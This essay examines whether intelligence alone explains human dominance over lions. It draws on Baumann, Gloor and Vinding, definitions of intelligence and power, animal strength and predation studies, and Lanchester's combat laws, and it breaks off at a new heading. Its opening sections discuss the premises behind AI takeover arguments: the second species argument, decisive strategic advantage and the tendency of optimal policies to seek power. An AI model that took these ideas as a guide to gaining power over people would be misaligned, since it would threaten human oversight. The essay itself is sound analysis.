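# Does intelligence alone win? Minds, tools, strength and numbers in killing and dominance

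## The claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions

Tobias Baumann's *Tool use and intelligence*, on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents a 2017 written exchange with Lukas Gloor that started with the sentence "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions". Both researchers, like the center, are interested in reducing future suffering. Similar claims are common in writing about artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to "the unique ingenuity of our brains" rather than to muscles or teeth. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a public introduction from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, attributes people's control over tigers to being smarter, not stronger. Such writers usually use the claim as a premise for the second species argument,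 which holds that AI may displace humans as humans displaced other animals. One can also examine the claim about people and big cats separately from that argument.

Baumann found the framing "a bit confused". People beat lions with weapons, which came from thousands of years of cultural evolution, in which people slowly built up skills and inventions and passed them on. Baumann added that a single human without technology doesn't rule the Earth any more than a lion does.

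Gloor answered that hominins (the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees) had driven megafauna (very large animals) to extinction on several continents, a considerable accomplishment for a species. Gloor did not see culture as a rival explanation, because culture had itself made people more intelligent, at least if "intelligence" means the capacity to achieve goals. Gloor added that a lion could not have used the tools anyway.

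The two had also discussed the views of a third writer, Magnus Vinding, who replied that July in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*. Vinding called the sentence simplistic. He argued that cognitive ability alone, "a competent head on a body without legs or arms", lets nobody escape a lion, and that humans took over through a combination of upright walking, vocal cords, dexterous hands and a brain that can acquire culture.

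### What the words mean

Baumann soon remarked that part of this disagreement is about vocabulary. Gloor had distinguished the cognitive machinery people are born with from what it can do after a lifetime of learning and practice with tools. Baumann proposed keeping "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and calling the ability to achieve goals "power". That convention is more useful because it lets us ask how much power comes from intelligence. But "innate" is a slightly awkward word here, because Baumann counts the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, as a gain in intelligence, and that rise was too quick for genes to explain much of it.

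Intelligence here means an individual brain's ability to learn, plan and solve problems, not counting its tools or helpers. It covers more than book-learning. Bostrom includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of that AI research institute, mocks people for saying that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys".

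Vinding doubts that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. A person can be a mathematical genius and socially inept, and an IQ score is like a country's GDP, an informative number that sums up many separate processes. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* reasonably answers that most ordinary concepts work this way. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than the author's grandmother doesn't require an essence of strength. It means only that Tyson would do better on a range of lifting and fighting tasks. "Humans are more intelligent than lions" is true in the same loose sense. Vinding's doubt is more forceful when the question is which cognitive abilities matter against a lion, since algebra is presumably not one of them. Lions can also solve problems. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Lions are the Brainiest of the Big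 Cats*, a lion had to pull a rope to release the latch on a hanging box of beef. Lions solved such puzzles, but leopards and tigers did not.

Power is the ability to get what one wants, whatever the source of that ability. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a mathematical paper on AI, gives two examples: money is power because it helps with most goals, and a physically restrained person has little power.

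Dominance means regularly getting one's way in conflicts with another party. Between species, it means control of land, food and survival. Within a group it means rank, which is a separate matter. Lions, for example, have no dominance hierarchy among themselves, unlike chimpanzees or spotted hyenas, according to PBS's *There Are No Actual Lion Kings*.

A decisive advantage is one large enough to settle a conflict whatever the other side has. The phrase comes from debates about AI, where the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough to achieve "complete world domination"; beating a lion takes less. According to the same entry, such an advantage depends on the situation. A technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, a weapon that decides a fight with a lion may not decide one with people who have the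 same weapon.

### How the claim becomes true by definition

Many AI researchers use "intelligence" in a different sense from Baumann's. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter based their definition on what earlier ones had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts towards goals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats their definition as one of the main candidates.

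*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals", which is almost the same as the Legg-Hutter definition of intelligence. With the Legg-Hutter wording, the sentence about lions says that the ability to achieve goals is the only advantage we have over them. This is trivially true, because anything that helped a person against a lion, whether a rifle, a wall or nine friends, would count as part of that ability. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) draws the natural conclusion that when two agents differ greatly in this kind of intelligence and want incompatible things, "the more intelligent of the two will typically succeed". The Future of Life Institute likewise says that a superintelligent AI is good at attaining its goals "by definition".

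The word "typically" is there for a reason, and the mathematics behind the definition shows what it is. Legg and Hutter score an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

summing over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so that simple environments weigh more. The score is a weighted sum over a great many situations. An agent can therefore come out far ahead overall and still lose in a particular one, such as open grassland at dusk without a spear. That is why the claim is only nearly true by definition.

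The agent in this formula is only a rule for choosing actions, so arms, claws and rifles all belong to the environment. This makes the formula closer to the cognitive sense of "intelligence" than its plain-English summary is. The argument becomes circular when someone uses the summary to score whole human beings, with their hands, guns and neighbours included.

Tying a clever person to a chair makes them less intelligent if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, but not if it is cognitive ability. Several definitions agree with the second view. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), also by Legg and Hutter, includes one from the computer scientist John McCarthy that restricts intelligence to "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*,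 is the optimal use of limited resources, so wealth alone doesn't make a person more intelligent. Even the Future of Life Institute, in a set of questions and answers, refers to the ability to "figure out how" to accomplish goals, and a person may figure out exactly how to stop a lion but lack the means to do it. Under any of these definitions, the claim about lions is again a factual one that could be false.

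### Three different contests

It also matters who is fighting. Baumann's first reply was about an individual without technology, while Gloor's answer was about what hominins had done to megafauna across continents, so both can be true.

One contest is between a single unarmed person and a single lion. Nobody in the exchange argues that the person would win. Gloor says the lion is going to eat Einstein, though not necessarily an indigenous hunter with experience of protecting people from lions. Einstein and the hunter both have human brains, and Einstein is if anything the cleverer in the usual sense, so the hunter's better prospects must come from something else, mostly what the hunter has learned. They may also come from equipment, but then the hunter is not really unarmed. The relevant evidence would be records of actual attacks and a physical comparison of humans and lions.

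A trained hunting party with weapons, by contrast, can expect to win. But it combines intelligence, weapons, numbers, practice and a plan, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Separating them would require testing, for example, the same hunters without spears, one hunter with a spear, and ten untrained people with spears. Nobody is going to run that experiment, so the closest evidence comes from accounts of hunts with different weapons and party sizes, models of combat, and cases where other animals attack in groups or use sticks.

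The contest between humans and lions as species is hardly a fight. The stakes are land, prey and survival over thousands of years. Ten thousand years ago, PBS reports, lion-like predators ranged from the Americas through Africa to Asia; African lions now live only south of the Sahara. Surveys mentioned in Faunalytics' *Do Animals Fear Humans More Than Lions?* found that humans hunt more prey than any other predator. Baumann was uneasy about calling this an accomplishment, because a species is not an agent with a plan. On Baumann's account, humans moved into a new ecological niche, technological civilisation, and some animals died out because they were not adapted to the change. This description seems right, but the result is still one-sided. A farmer who fences a valley for cattle takes it from lions without having to meet one. The relevant evidence is about when and where the populations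 and ranges of large carnivores shrank, and whether people or the climate caused it.

This kind of dominance is also of limited use to the individual. In *Lions*, a chapter of a book about predators and people, Hart (2023) asks the reader to imagine being a villager in the Lindi region of south-eastern Tanzania. Humans as a species have on the whole beaten lions, but that gives the villager little protection on a dark path.

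### Three meanings of "alone"

The original claim is that intelligence is our "only" advantage over lions. People who repeat the idea tend to say that humans rule through intelligence "alone", by which they can mean at least three things.

Taken literally, "only" means that humans have no other advantage, so a single non-cognitive advantage that matters would refute the claim. Vinding proposes upright walking, vocal cords and hands. The usual argument for the claim works by elimination. In the Oxford Martin School's summary of Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. Elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete, and this one leaves out hands and other people. Anatomy can help test the claim, as can comparisons with clever animals that have poor hands and dexterous animals that have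 smaller brains.

The claim may also mean that intelligence is enough by itself, so that a sufficiently good mind would win without any other advantage. We can test this by taking the other advantages away, and for the unarmed encounter the answer is already fairly clear. Gloor does not defend this meaning in general either, and thinks that a superintelligence in the Stone Age would most likely be lost and might run out of electricity. Gloor's larger case is that some environments reward intelligence far more than others. History offers another test, if there were long periods when people had modern brains but little technology. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that there were, because early humans presumably had about the same potential for science and mathematics as people today, and the great leap in ability came much later, through culture. That potential has to be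 presumed, since a fossil skull preserves the size of a brain but not what its owner could have learned. If Vinding is right, however, people had modern brains for a very long time before they became powerful.

Thoughtful defenders of the claim usually have the third meaning in mind. They accept that weapons, numbers and organisation matter, but say that intelligence is the ultimate cause of all three. When people tell Yudkowsky that "intelligence is no match for a gun", he replies that they talk "as if guns had grown on trees". Bostrom writes that every invention and theory has passed through "the birth canal of the human intellect". Examples of lions eating unarmed people cannot refute the claim in this sense, and neither can a list of present differences between humans and lions, because the claim is about where those differences came from.

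The claim still goes further than the argument for it. Every invention passed through a human mind, which shows that minds were necessary. But nearly every invention also depended on human hands and on teachers, and by the same reasoning each of those would be the ultimate cause too. Also, the person holding the rifle did not invent it and in most cases could not have. Baumann describes tools as the contribution of "billions of agents in the past and present" and says the lion had the bad luck that nobody was working for it.

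The evidence would mainly be the order in which these advantages appeared and which depended on which. If larger brains came first and led to better weapons, closer cooperation and more dexterous hands, the view that intelligence is the ultimate cause would be much better supported. If some of those came earlier and made a large brain worth having, then intelligence is as much a product of the other advantages as their source. At least one item on Vinding's list did come earlier, since hominins were walking upright, with their hands free, long before their brains tripled in size.

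## Strength, size and natural weapons

A fight between two animals without tools depends mainly on body mass. The heavier animal has more muscle for pushing and holding, and it can lose more blood before it weakens. Teeth and claws let an animal use its muscle to wound. Speed matters mostly before the fight, because the faster animal can usually choose whether to fight. Surprise can matter more than any of these, because a leopard that bites its prey's throat in the first second does not need to outlast it.

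These advantages do not always go together. MacNulty et al. (2009) followed 94 individually known wolves hunting elk in Yellowstone National Park. Bigger wolves were better at grappling with and subduing an elk, but weight above 39 kg did not make them better at picking one out of a group, which depends more on running.

An attacker also risks injury, and even a small wound can kill. Boesch (1991), in *The Effects of Leopard Predation on Grouping Patterns in Forest Chimpanzees*, described Falstaff, an adult male chimpanzee in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast who survived a leopard's attack with 16 wounds. Fifteen healed quickly, but the other, a small claw hole in his side, most probably became infected, and he died two months later. A leopard hunts alone, so a meal is not worth a wound like that. Predators therefore have good reason to prefer victims they can kill quickly, and an animal that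 has no hope of winning can sometimes deter a predator by looking likely to hurt it.

### How well size predicts the killer

Carnivores of different species kill each other often enough to show how much size matters when both animals have teeth. Palomares and Caro (1999), in *Interspecific Killing among Mammalian Carnivores*, searched the literature and found 97 pairs of species in which one had certainly killed a member of the other. They did not count remains in stomachs or droppings, because the eater might have found the victim already dead.

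The larger species was the killer in 24 of the 26 pairs of carnivore species in which one killed both adults and young of the other. In one of the two exceptions, packs of wolves killed adult black bears. Smaller carnivores do kill larger ones, but mostly the young. Leopards, for example, kill only young lions, while lions kill leopards of any age.

Hunting in groups lets animals kill much larger victims relative to their own weight. On average, the victims of solitary species weighed 0.47 times as much as their killers, while those of group-living species weighed 3.84 times as much, and about 12 times in the most extreme case. These averages are rough because they come from only nine solitary and six group-living species.

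For the eight solitary species known to kill adults of other carnivores, Palomares and Caro also fitted a line to the heaviest victim of each:

log(victim's weight) = −0.065 + 0.731 × log(killer's weight).

Because 0.731 is less than one, victims' weight rises proportionally less than killers' weight. A killer ten times as heavy takes victims only about five times as heavy. The killer's weight accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in victims' weight, a large share for a single factor, though other factors may matter. Each solitary species also seems to have an upper limit on the weight of its victims. In south-western Spain, the Spanish lynx kills animals of 2 to 7 kg, including foxes and mongooses, but not badgers of 7 to 9 kg.

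This evidence covers killings that happened, not fights that either animal could have started. Many weaker carnivores survive by avoiding stronger ones. Cheetahs avoid places where lions are common, and Palomares and Caro mention unpublished results in which female cheetahs that reacted faster to recordings of lions and hyenas reproduced more successfully.

Here are approximate weights for the animals that people usually compare themselves with:

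| Animal | Adult weight | Compared with a 65 kg person | Natural weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 30–60 kg | 0.5–0.9 | Large canine teeth, powerful grip |
| Leopard | 25–70 kg | 0.4–1.1 | Claws, long canine teeth |
| Gorilla, male | 140–200 kg | 2.2–3.1 | Large canine teeth, powerful arms |
| Lion | 110–240 kg | 1.7–3.7 | Claws, long canine teeth |

A 65 kg person weighs about 36% as much as a 180 kg lion, so a person is an ordinary-sized victim for a solitary killer of that weight. A leopard is closer to a person's weight, so by weight alone an adult should be a risky choice for it. But the rule comes from victims that could bite back effectively. Humans have short teeth and fingernails that make poor weapons, so the rule probably overstates the risk of attacking a person. Leopards also sometimes kill prey much heavier than themselves.

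### How strong apes really are

*The evolution of human fatigue resistance*, a review, gives reasons to doubt the 1920s tests behind the common claim that a chimpanzee is several times as strong as a man. The tests suggested that chimpanzees were three to four times as strong as men for their body mass, but according to the review, their methods had problems and other researchers could not replicate the results.

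O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017), in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution*, reviewed the available measurements and found a much smaller advantage, with chimpanzees outperforming humans by about 1.5 times on average, per kilogram of body mass. Single chimpanzee muscle fibres contracted much as human fibres do, but about 67% were fast-twitch fibres, which produce a lot of power and tire quickly. Human muscle has more slow-twitch fibres, which are weaker but tire more slowly. In computer simulations, a chimpanzee muscle produced 1.35 times as much maximum force and power in movement as a human muscle of similar size, because it had more fast-twitch fibres and its fibres were longer.

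People usually overlook that chimpanzees' strength advantage over humans is measured per kilogram. If a 45 kg chimpanzee is 1.5 times as strong for its weight as a person, it is about as strong in total as a 68 kg person. One early follow-up to the 1920s tests found no difference in absolute strength between chimpanzees and humans. A chimpanzee would still be a very dangerous opponent, in large part because of its teeth and its willingness to use them.

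Other tests have shown somewhat larger gaps. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* describes a task in which 42 people, five chimpanzees and six macaques pulled on adjustable weights, and the humans did about half as well as the others. The people included university basketball players and professional climbers. But *Jocks versus Geeks*, a commentary on that work, cautions that the species carry their muscle in different places, that the apparatus may have given some of them better leverage, and that the animals may have tried harder because they were pulling for food.

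Since 2017, researchers have extended the muscle measurements to other apes. In *Human and African ape myosin heavy chain content*, Queeno, Reiser and colleagues (2023) analysed 35 muscles from the pelvis and hind limbs of a western gorilla. They combined the results with chimpanzee data and found that humans differ from the African apes by 31% on average in slow-fibre content. In data from 2,033 people, the effects of exercise, bed rest and spaceflight on slow-fibre content ranged from a 9.3% fall to a 2.3% rise, which is too little to close that gap.

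Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025), in *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, tested 49 fibres from a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, against 85 from young men. The bonobo's fast fibres were larger and each produced about 74% more power, but power per unit of volume was no different, so a higher share of fast fibres again looks like the best explanation for the ape's strength. The bonobo fibres all came from one female that had died of heart failure, so the result needs repeating.

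None of this evidence measures how hard a gorilla can pull. If gorillas, like chimpanzees, were 1.5 times as strong as humans relative to body weight, a 160 kg male would be between three and four times as strong as a 65 kg person, mostly because of his size. This is a guess based on figures for chimpanzees and humans.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that hominins lost this explosive power over the past seven or eight million years because evolution favoured repetitive movement that uses little energy. This suits an animal that walks long distances, but having less power is a disadvantage in a close fight with a predator such as a leopard. The same arms did turn out to be good at throwing.

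### Clever animals that leopards eat

Leopard attacks on chimpanzees suggest that intelligence does not reliably protect an unarmed animal. Isbell (1994) reviewed predation on primates and concluded that smaller species may suffer more, but that even the largest are vulnerable. The best-known evidence about chimpanzees comes from Taï, where Boesch's team recorded 22 reasonably certain encounters with leopards over five years. Four chimpanzees died, and leopards wounded six adults.

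Two of the deaths show how little time the victims had. Nine-year-old Tina died from a bite to the throat that broke a vertebra in her neck. Salome, an adult weighing 32 kg, died almost at once when a canine tooth pierced her chest wall. Her ten-year-old son screamed from a tree, but the rest of the group was out of earshot. Chimpanzees in large parties were not safe either, because they could see only about 20 metres in dense forest and could come to help only after the leopard had struck.

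The leopards may also have picked easy targets. Salome was very old and seemed to be full of parasites, and Tina had misshapen hands with missing fingers. Still, Boesch estimated that only 9% to 18% of leopard attacks killed a chimpanzee.

*First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter* (Corredor-Ospina, Kreyer and colleagues, 2021) cites Boesch for the statement that leopards caused "almost 40% of adult mortality cases" in some populations. Boesch actually calculated that leopards caused 39% of deaths at all ages, and most of those deaths were extrapolated.

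Boesch divided the four known deaths by the average number of chimpanzees within earshot of one another, about 43, and by the five years of study. He then multiplied the result by 1.08, because observers frighten leopards away, and by 2.78, because the observers were with the chimpanzees for only 36% of daylight hours. This gave a death rate of 0.055 per chimpanzee per year, or 16 to 17 deaths in a community of about 60 over five years. Those deaths would be about 39% of the 43 chimpanzees that died or vanished for reasons other than emigration (a different 43, matching the earlier figure by coincidence).

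Each known death therefore counts as about four deaths in the estimate. With one fewer known death, the estimate would have been about 29%. Only 16 of the 43 lost chimpanzees were adults, so the estimate cannot be right for adult mortality unless leopards took adults and young in the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

Zuberbühler and Jenny (2002), in *Leopard predation and primate evolution*, give stronger reasons for doubt. They examined 200 leopard droppings from the same forest and found chimpanzee remains in one. An earlier study had found none in 215. They also tracked two leopards by radio. The female, Adele, often hid near groups of monkeys but never approached a party of chimpanzees. She moved away 6 of the 15 times she heard chimpanzees nearby.

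But droppings are weaker evidence than they look, because chimpanzees are rare. Taï has about 2.6 of them per square kilometre, compared with nearly 124 red colobus monkeys. The 100 square kilometres where Jenny collected droppings would hold about 260 chimpanzees, and at Boesch's rate leopards would kill 14 of them a year. At least seven leopards used the area, so each would eat about two chimpanzees a year, in a diet made up mostly of animals under 10 kg. We might therefore expect chimpanzee remains in a few droppings rather than just one, but not in many more. Individual leopards also prefer different prey, so one that had learned to hunt chimpanzees could have done much of the killing during the years Boesch studied.

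Records from elsewhere suggest that Taï is unusual. At Mahale in Tanzania, Kyoto University's *Causes of mortality in M group chimpanzees during 19 years (1980-1999)* lists 207 deaths, including 56 from disease and six from predators. All six were in 1989, when lions had moved into the area. Predators may have killed more, because the cause of another 91 deaths is unknown.

*Mortality rates among wild chimpanzees* (Hill, Boesch and colleagues, 2001) compared survival at five sites. Survival was worst at Taï and Mahale and among the best at Gombe, which has very few leopards. Predation would produce this pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant, and 25 of the 97 deaths at Taï occurred during a period of Ebola.

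It seems safe to say that leopards regularly kill chimpanzees at Taï, occasionally including healthy-looking adults, but that nobody knows whether they cause closer to 10% or 40% of deaths. Corredor-Ospina and colleagues point out that human observers keep predators away, so field studies tend to underestimate the danger.

Zuberbühler and Jenny think leopards kill fewer chimpanzees than the chimpanzees' numbers and group size would predict, perhaps because chimpanzees are too large to fall within the leopard's main range of prey. Among the eight monkey species at Taï, however, leopards ate more of the larger ones. Size may protect a primate only once it is large enough to be dangerous. Numbers can also protect it. Chimpanzees in groups chase leopards, and Southern, Deschner and Pika observed groups in Gabon killing infant gorillas (*Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes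 troglodytes) on gorillas*, 2021).

Intelligence may help unarmed animals before an attack begins, by making them harder to surprise. Zuberbühler and Jenny suggest that the main effect of leopards on primates has been on their minds. Diana monkeys can tell the screams of chimpanzees that have met a leopard from the screams of chimpanzees quarrelling among themselves. Monkeys that live on the edge of a chimpanzee territory are worse at this, so they probably have to learn the difference. Knowing the area also seems to help, since Isbell found that primates can suffer more predation when they move through unfamiliar places. Zuberbühler and Jenny say their idea still needs more rigorous tests, but it is a plausible way for intelligence to protect an unarmed animal, since a monkey that understands the alarm can climb a tree before the leopard arrives.

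### People and lions

Lions still eat people, even though people are more intelligent than any of these animals. *Lion Attacks on Humans in Tanzania* (Packer et al., 2005) counted at least 563 people killed and 308 injured between 1990 and 2004. Attacks were most frequent at harvest time, when farmers sleep in flimsy shelters in their fields to keep bush pigs off the crops. Lions also pulled people out of bed and caught children playing outside. Packer's group later found that the danger was greatest in the days after a full moon, when the first hours of the night are dark and people are still up.

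These are hardly fair fights, since a spear is not much use to someone who is asleep. The villagers knew that lions were dangerous, especially in the dark, but they had no way to guard a field without sleeping in it. Vinding attributes our advantage over lions mostly to not needing to get near them, but farmers protecting their maize from bush pigs have to go where the lions are.

Vinding imagines a competent head without limbs that could only "think of and regret" the useful tools it wished it had, whereas a farmer can at least run, climb or shout for the neighbours.

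## Numbers and coordination

The neighbours help more if they can all reach the lion at once. If nine people surround it in an open field, all nine can hit it. In a narrow doorway only the person in front can, and the other eight mostly wait to take over. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, described this difference with equations in a 1916 book about aircraft in war. Biologists have since used his equations to work out when many weak fighters beat a few strong ones.

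### Lanchester's laws

Let A and B be the numbers of fighters on two sides, and let a and b be their fighting ability, which here means the rate at which one fighter puts opponents out of action. If everybody can attack at once, each side's losses depend on how many opponents it has and how good they are:

dA/dt = −b·B and dB/dt = −a·A.

The winner depends on the sign of a·A² − b·B². This quantity's rate of change is 2a·A·(−b·B) − 2b·B·(−a·A), which is zero, so it stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, side A cannot run out of fighters. A side's strength is therefore its fighting ability times the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name.

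Now suppose that the battle is a series of duels, and that spare members of the larger side wait their turn. The number of duels under way, D, is the smaller of A and B, so

dA/dt = −b·D and dB/dt = −a·D.

This time a·A − b·B stays constant, because its rate of change is −a·b·D + b·a·D = 0. Strength is now fighting ability times numbers, a result known as the linear law.

If ten fighters face five equally good ones, the ten win with five left under the linear law. Under the square law they win with between eight and nine left, because √(10² − 5²) is about 8.7. The larger side lands more blows and each of its members receives fewer, so its lead widens as the fight goes on. To draw, the five would have to be twice as good as their opponents under the linear law and four times as good under the square law.

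The square law suits open ground and weapons that work at a distance, while the linear law suits tunnels, doorways and single combat. Lanchester also derived the linear law for a case without duels, in which targets become harder to find as enemy numbers fall.

### Testing the laws on ants

Animals rarely fight in the way the square law requires. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, point out that Lanchester had projectile weapons in mind. A gun protects its owner only by killing the enemy first, and ten archers can shoot as many people per minute against 100 opponents as against 40. But an animal that bites and grapples has to reach its opponent, and the size and strength that make it dangerous also make it hard to hurt.

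Extra attackers also bring diminishing returns. Two animals may kill an opponent much faster than one, but adding a tenth to nine makes little difference. In one version of Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model, attackers reach half of their maximum killing rate when they outnumber the victim three to one. They would reach 77% at ten to one and 97% at a hundred to one, so adding ninety attackers to the first ten would raise the rate by only about a quarter.

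Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons allow for some of this by writing a side's strength as a^λ·A^θ, where a is individual fighting ability and A is the number of fighters. The square law has θ = 2 and λ = 1, and the linear law has both equal to 1. If ability protects an animal as much as it harms the enemy, λ is 2, and individual ability can then matter more than numbers, even where several animals often attack one.

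In 2003, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons knew of no study that had tested Lanchester's laws against casualties in animal fights. Data from human wars mostly did not fit the square law. In 2005, Plowes and Adams tested the square law on fire ants and did not confirm it.

Another set of ant battles fits neither law well. For *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* (2014), Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues put two related species in a dish for five hours. *Lasius paralienus* is slightly larger and stronger in duels. *Lasius neglectus*, an invasive species, is more aggressive, and two or three of its ants will attack a single opponent together. With ten ants on each side, an average of 7.6 *paralienus* and 3.6 *neglectus* survived. When five *paralienus* faced 15 *neglectus*, an average of 1.4 *paralienus* and 12.6 *neglectus* survived, so numbers clearly mattered.

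Under the linear law, however, the ratio of deaths on the two sides should be the same whatever the starting numbers. Over the seven match-ups, it ranged from about 0.14 to 1.5. The corresponding ratio for the square law, which uses squared numbers, was somewhat steadier but still far from constant, ranging from about 0.09 to 0.49. Each figure comes from the average of only five battles, so part of the variation must be luck.

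The idea that terrain matters has better support. In *Ant warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) first staged battles in the video game Age of Empires II. On an open map, a small army of strong knights could defeat as many as 50 weaker swordsmen. On a map where water funnelled the swordsmen together, nine knights could defeat as many as 70.

The team then set 20 Australian meat ants against Argentine ants, which are about a quarter as long, in plastic containers with either bare floors or wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips. According to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, the meat ants killed every Argentine ant in every battle, even when they faced 200, so the strips affected only how many meat ants died. The experiment supports Lanchester's point that open ground favours the side with more fighters, but it is weaker evidence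 that a side's strength rises with exactly the square of its numbers.

### A hundred men and a gorilla

In spring 2025, people on social media argued about whether 100 unarmed men could beat one male gorilla. Under the square law, the gorilla needs 100², or 10,000, times a man's fighting ability to draw. Under the linear law, it needs 100 times. If all the men could attack at once, a gorilla with 1,000 times a man's ability would lose after putting about five of them out of action. If they attacked one at a time, it would win with about nine-tenths of its strength left.

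A gorilla is perhaps three or four times as strong as a man, but its ratio could still be around 1,000 because the ratio multiplies attack by defence. A gorilla that was 32 times as good as a man at disabling people, and 32 times as hard to disable, would have a ratio of about 1,000, though nobody has measured either number.

A hundred men can't all reach one gorilla at once. Suppose eight can, and others step in as men fall. If the gorilla's blows weaken steadily as its injuries mount, it needs a ratio of about 1,500 to draw. (With room for k men, it needs 200k − k².) If it could fight at full strength until it collapsed, about 770 would be enough. A gorilla with a ratio of 1,000 would therefore win if it kept its full strength, but lose if it weakened steadily. In the second case, about 62 men would fall before the gorilla did, compared with five if all hundred could attack at once.

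According to Futurism, Ron Magill of Zoo Miami told Rolling Stone that the men would beat the gorilla, but with terrible casualties, because only a few could attack at a time. He thought they should surround it and pin its limbs in a "human straightjacket".

Pinning matters because numbers only multiply whatever ability each fighter has. If one man's punches do the gorilla no harm, b is zero, and a hundred men punching it do no harm either. But several men can hold down an arm that no single man could, and once the gorilla cannot move, they can hurt it. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons likewise note that a pair of animals can be more than twice as deadly as one if one partner holds or distracts the victim. Coordination helps from the start of the fight, whereas the square law's advantage builds as casualties mount.

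Tara Stoinski, who heads the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund and has studied gorillas for over 30 years, also backed the men. She says in Michigan Public's *Gorillas have a big fight ahead of them* that they could strategise, take turns and wear the gorilla down. The news site JOE also reports her remark that some could attack from behind while the gorilla fought off those in front. Turn-taking helps even under the linear law, which doesn't account for fatigue. A gorilla fighting its fortieth opponent is less dangerous than it was at the start, while the fortieth man is fresh.

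Cat Hobaiter, a primatologist at the University of St Andrews, disagreed, telling Rolling Stone that "100 guys wouldn't stand a chance". Mountain gorillas live at about 10,000 feet, where an ordinary person is out of breath after a few stairs. In her view, one punch would floor a man, and anyone who kept attacking after the gorilla had knocked out the first eight would not be able to outsmart it.

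That joke points to the biggest gap in both laws, which assume that nobody runs away. In the version with room for eight men and a ratio of 1,000, the gorilla has lost less than a tenth of its strength when the eighth man goes down. The remaining men would have to trust that their method was working even though it didn't look that way. Each man would also be better off letting someone else go first, and if enough of them held back, only a handful of the hundred would fight.

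Stoinski and Hobaiter seem to be imagining different men in different places, and both could be right. If the rough estimate of a gorilla's strength is right, eight fit men at sea level could probably hold one down once they had grabbed it. Getting the first eight to try is harder. In *Who would win in a fight between 100 men and 1 gorilla?*, Joannes-Boyau (2025) expects the gorilla to win any one-on-one fight but humans to win in the end through cooperation. However, he also gives the humans weapons, drones and fire, which makes it a different contest.

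Gorillas also run away. Stoinski and Magill both call them gentle giants, and Magill says that they avoid such fights whenever possible.

### When chimpanzees attacked gorillas

In 2019, chimpanzees twice attacked gorillas in Loango National Park in Gabon, in fights a little like this contest but with chimpanzees in place of the men. Southern and colleagues, who watched both attacks, had seen nine earlier meetings between the two species. All were peaceful, and in two the animals fed in the same trees.

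On 6 February, 27 chimpanzees were returning from a long trip into a neighbouring community's territory. The party split up, and 18 of them came across five gorillas in a thicket: a silverback (a mature male), three females and an infant. Twelve minutes later, the silverback charged an adolescent female chimpanzee called Gia and knocked her into the air. About nine males and at least one adult female then surrounded him, repeatedly jumping down on him and hitting him. He retreated about 30 metres with the rest of his group.

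By 17:22 a male chimpanzee had the infant. Several others inspected it, one hit it and another dragged it by the foot. At 17:36 it stopped making sounds. Gia had severe injuries and two males had minor ones. Nobody saw a chimpanzee eat any of the infant.

On 11 December, another party of chimpanzees, 27 in all, found seven gorillas in a tall tree. The silverback barked at the human observers, and they moved back. Three minutes later he climbed down and fled, and no chimpanzee followed him. Chimpanzees surrounded one mother as she came down, and a male briefly pulled the infant from her belly, but she pulled it back and escaped. Four males then chased a second mother up the tree, down again and into a tangle of lianas. She came out without her infant, and a minute later an adolescent chimpanzee was holding its body. An adult female chimpanzee ate most of it.

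The chimpanzees outnumbered the gorillas by nearly four to one both times. In February about ten of them attacked the silverback, and together those ten weighed more than twice as much as he did. That was enough to make him retreat, but not to kill him. Only infants died, as is usual when smaller carnivores kill larger ones. Hyenas sometimes kill lions, but Southern and colleagues note that they do so only in coalitions.

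The December attack is weaker evidence about the effect of numbers, because the silverback had left before any chimpanzee touched a gorilla. Southern and colleagues accept that their own presence may have helped drive him away, since the gorillas, unlike the chimpanzees, were not used to people.

The reason for the attacks is also unclear. The chimpanzees were noisier beforehand and much less interested in the meat afterwards than they are when they hunt. They may have been competing with the gorillas for food, since both attacks happened in months when fruit was scarce and the two species were eating much the same things. Or the chimpanzees may have treated the gorillas as they treat neighbouring chimpanzees, since one attack followed a patrol of the territory's borders and the other came at the start of what looked like a patrol.

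### Raids on other chimpanzees

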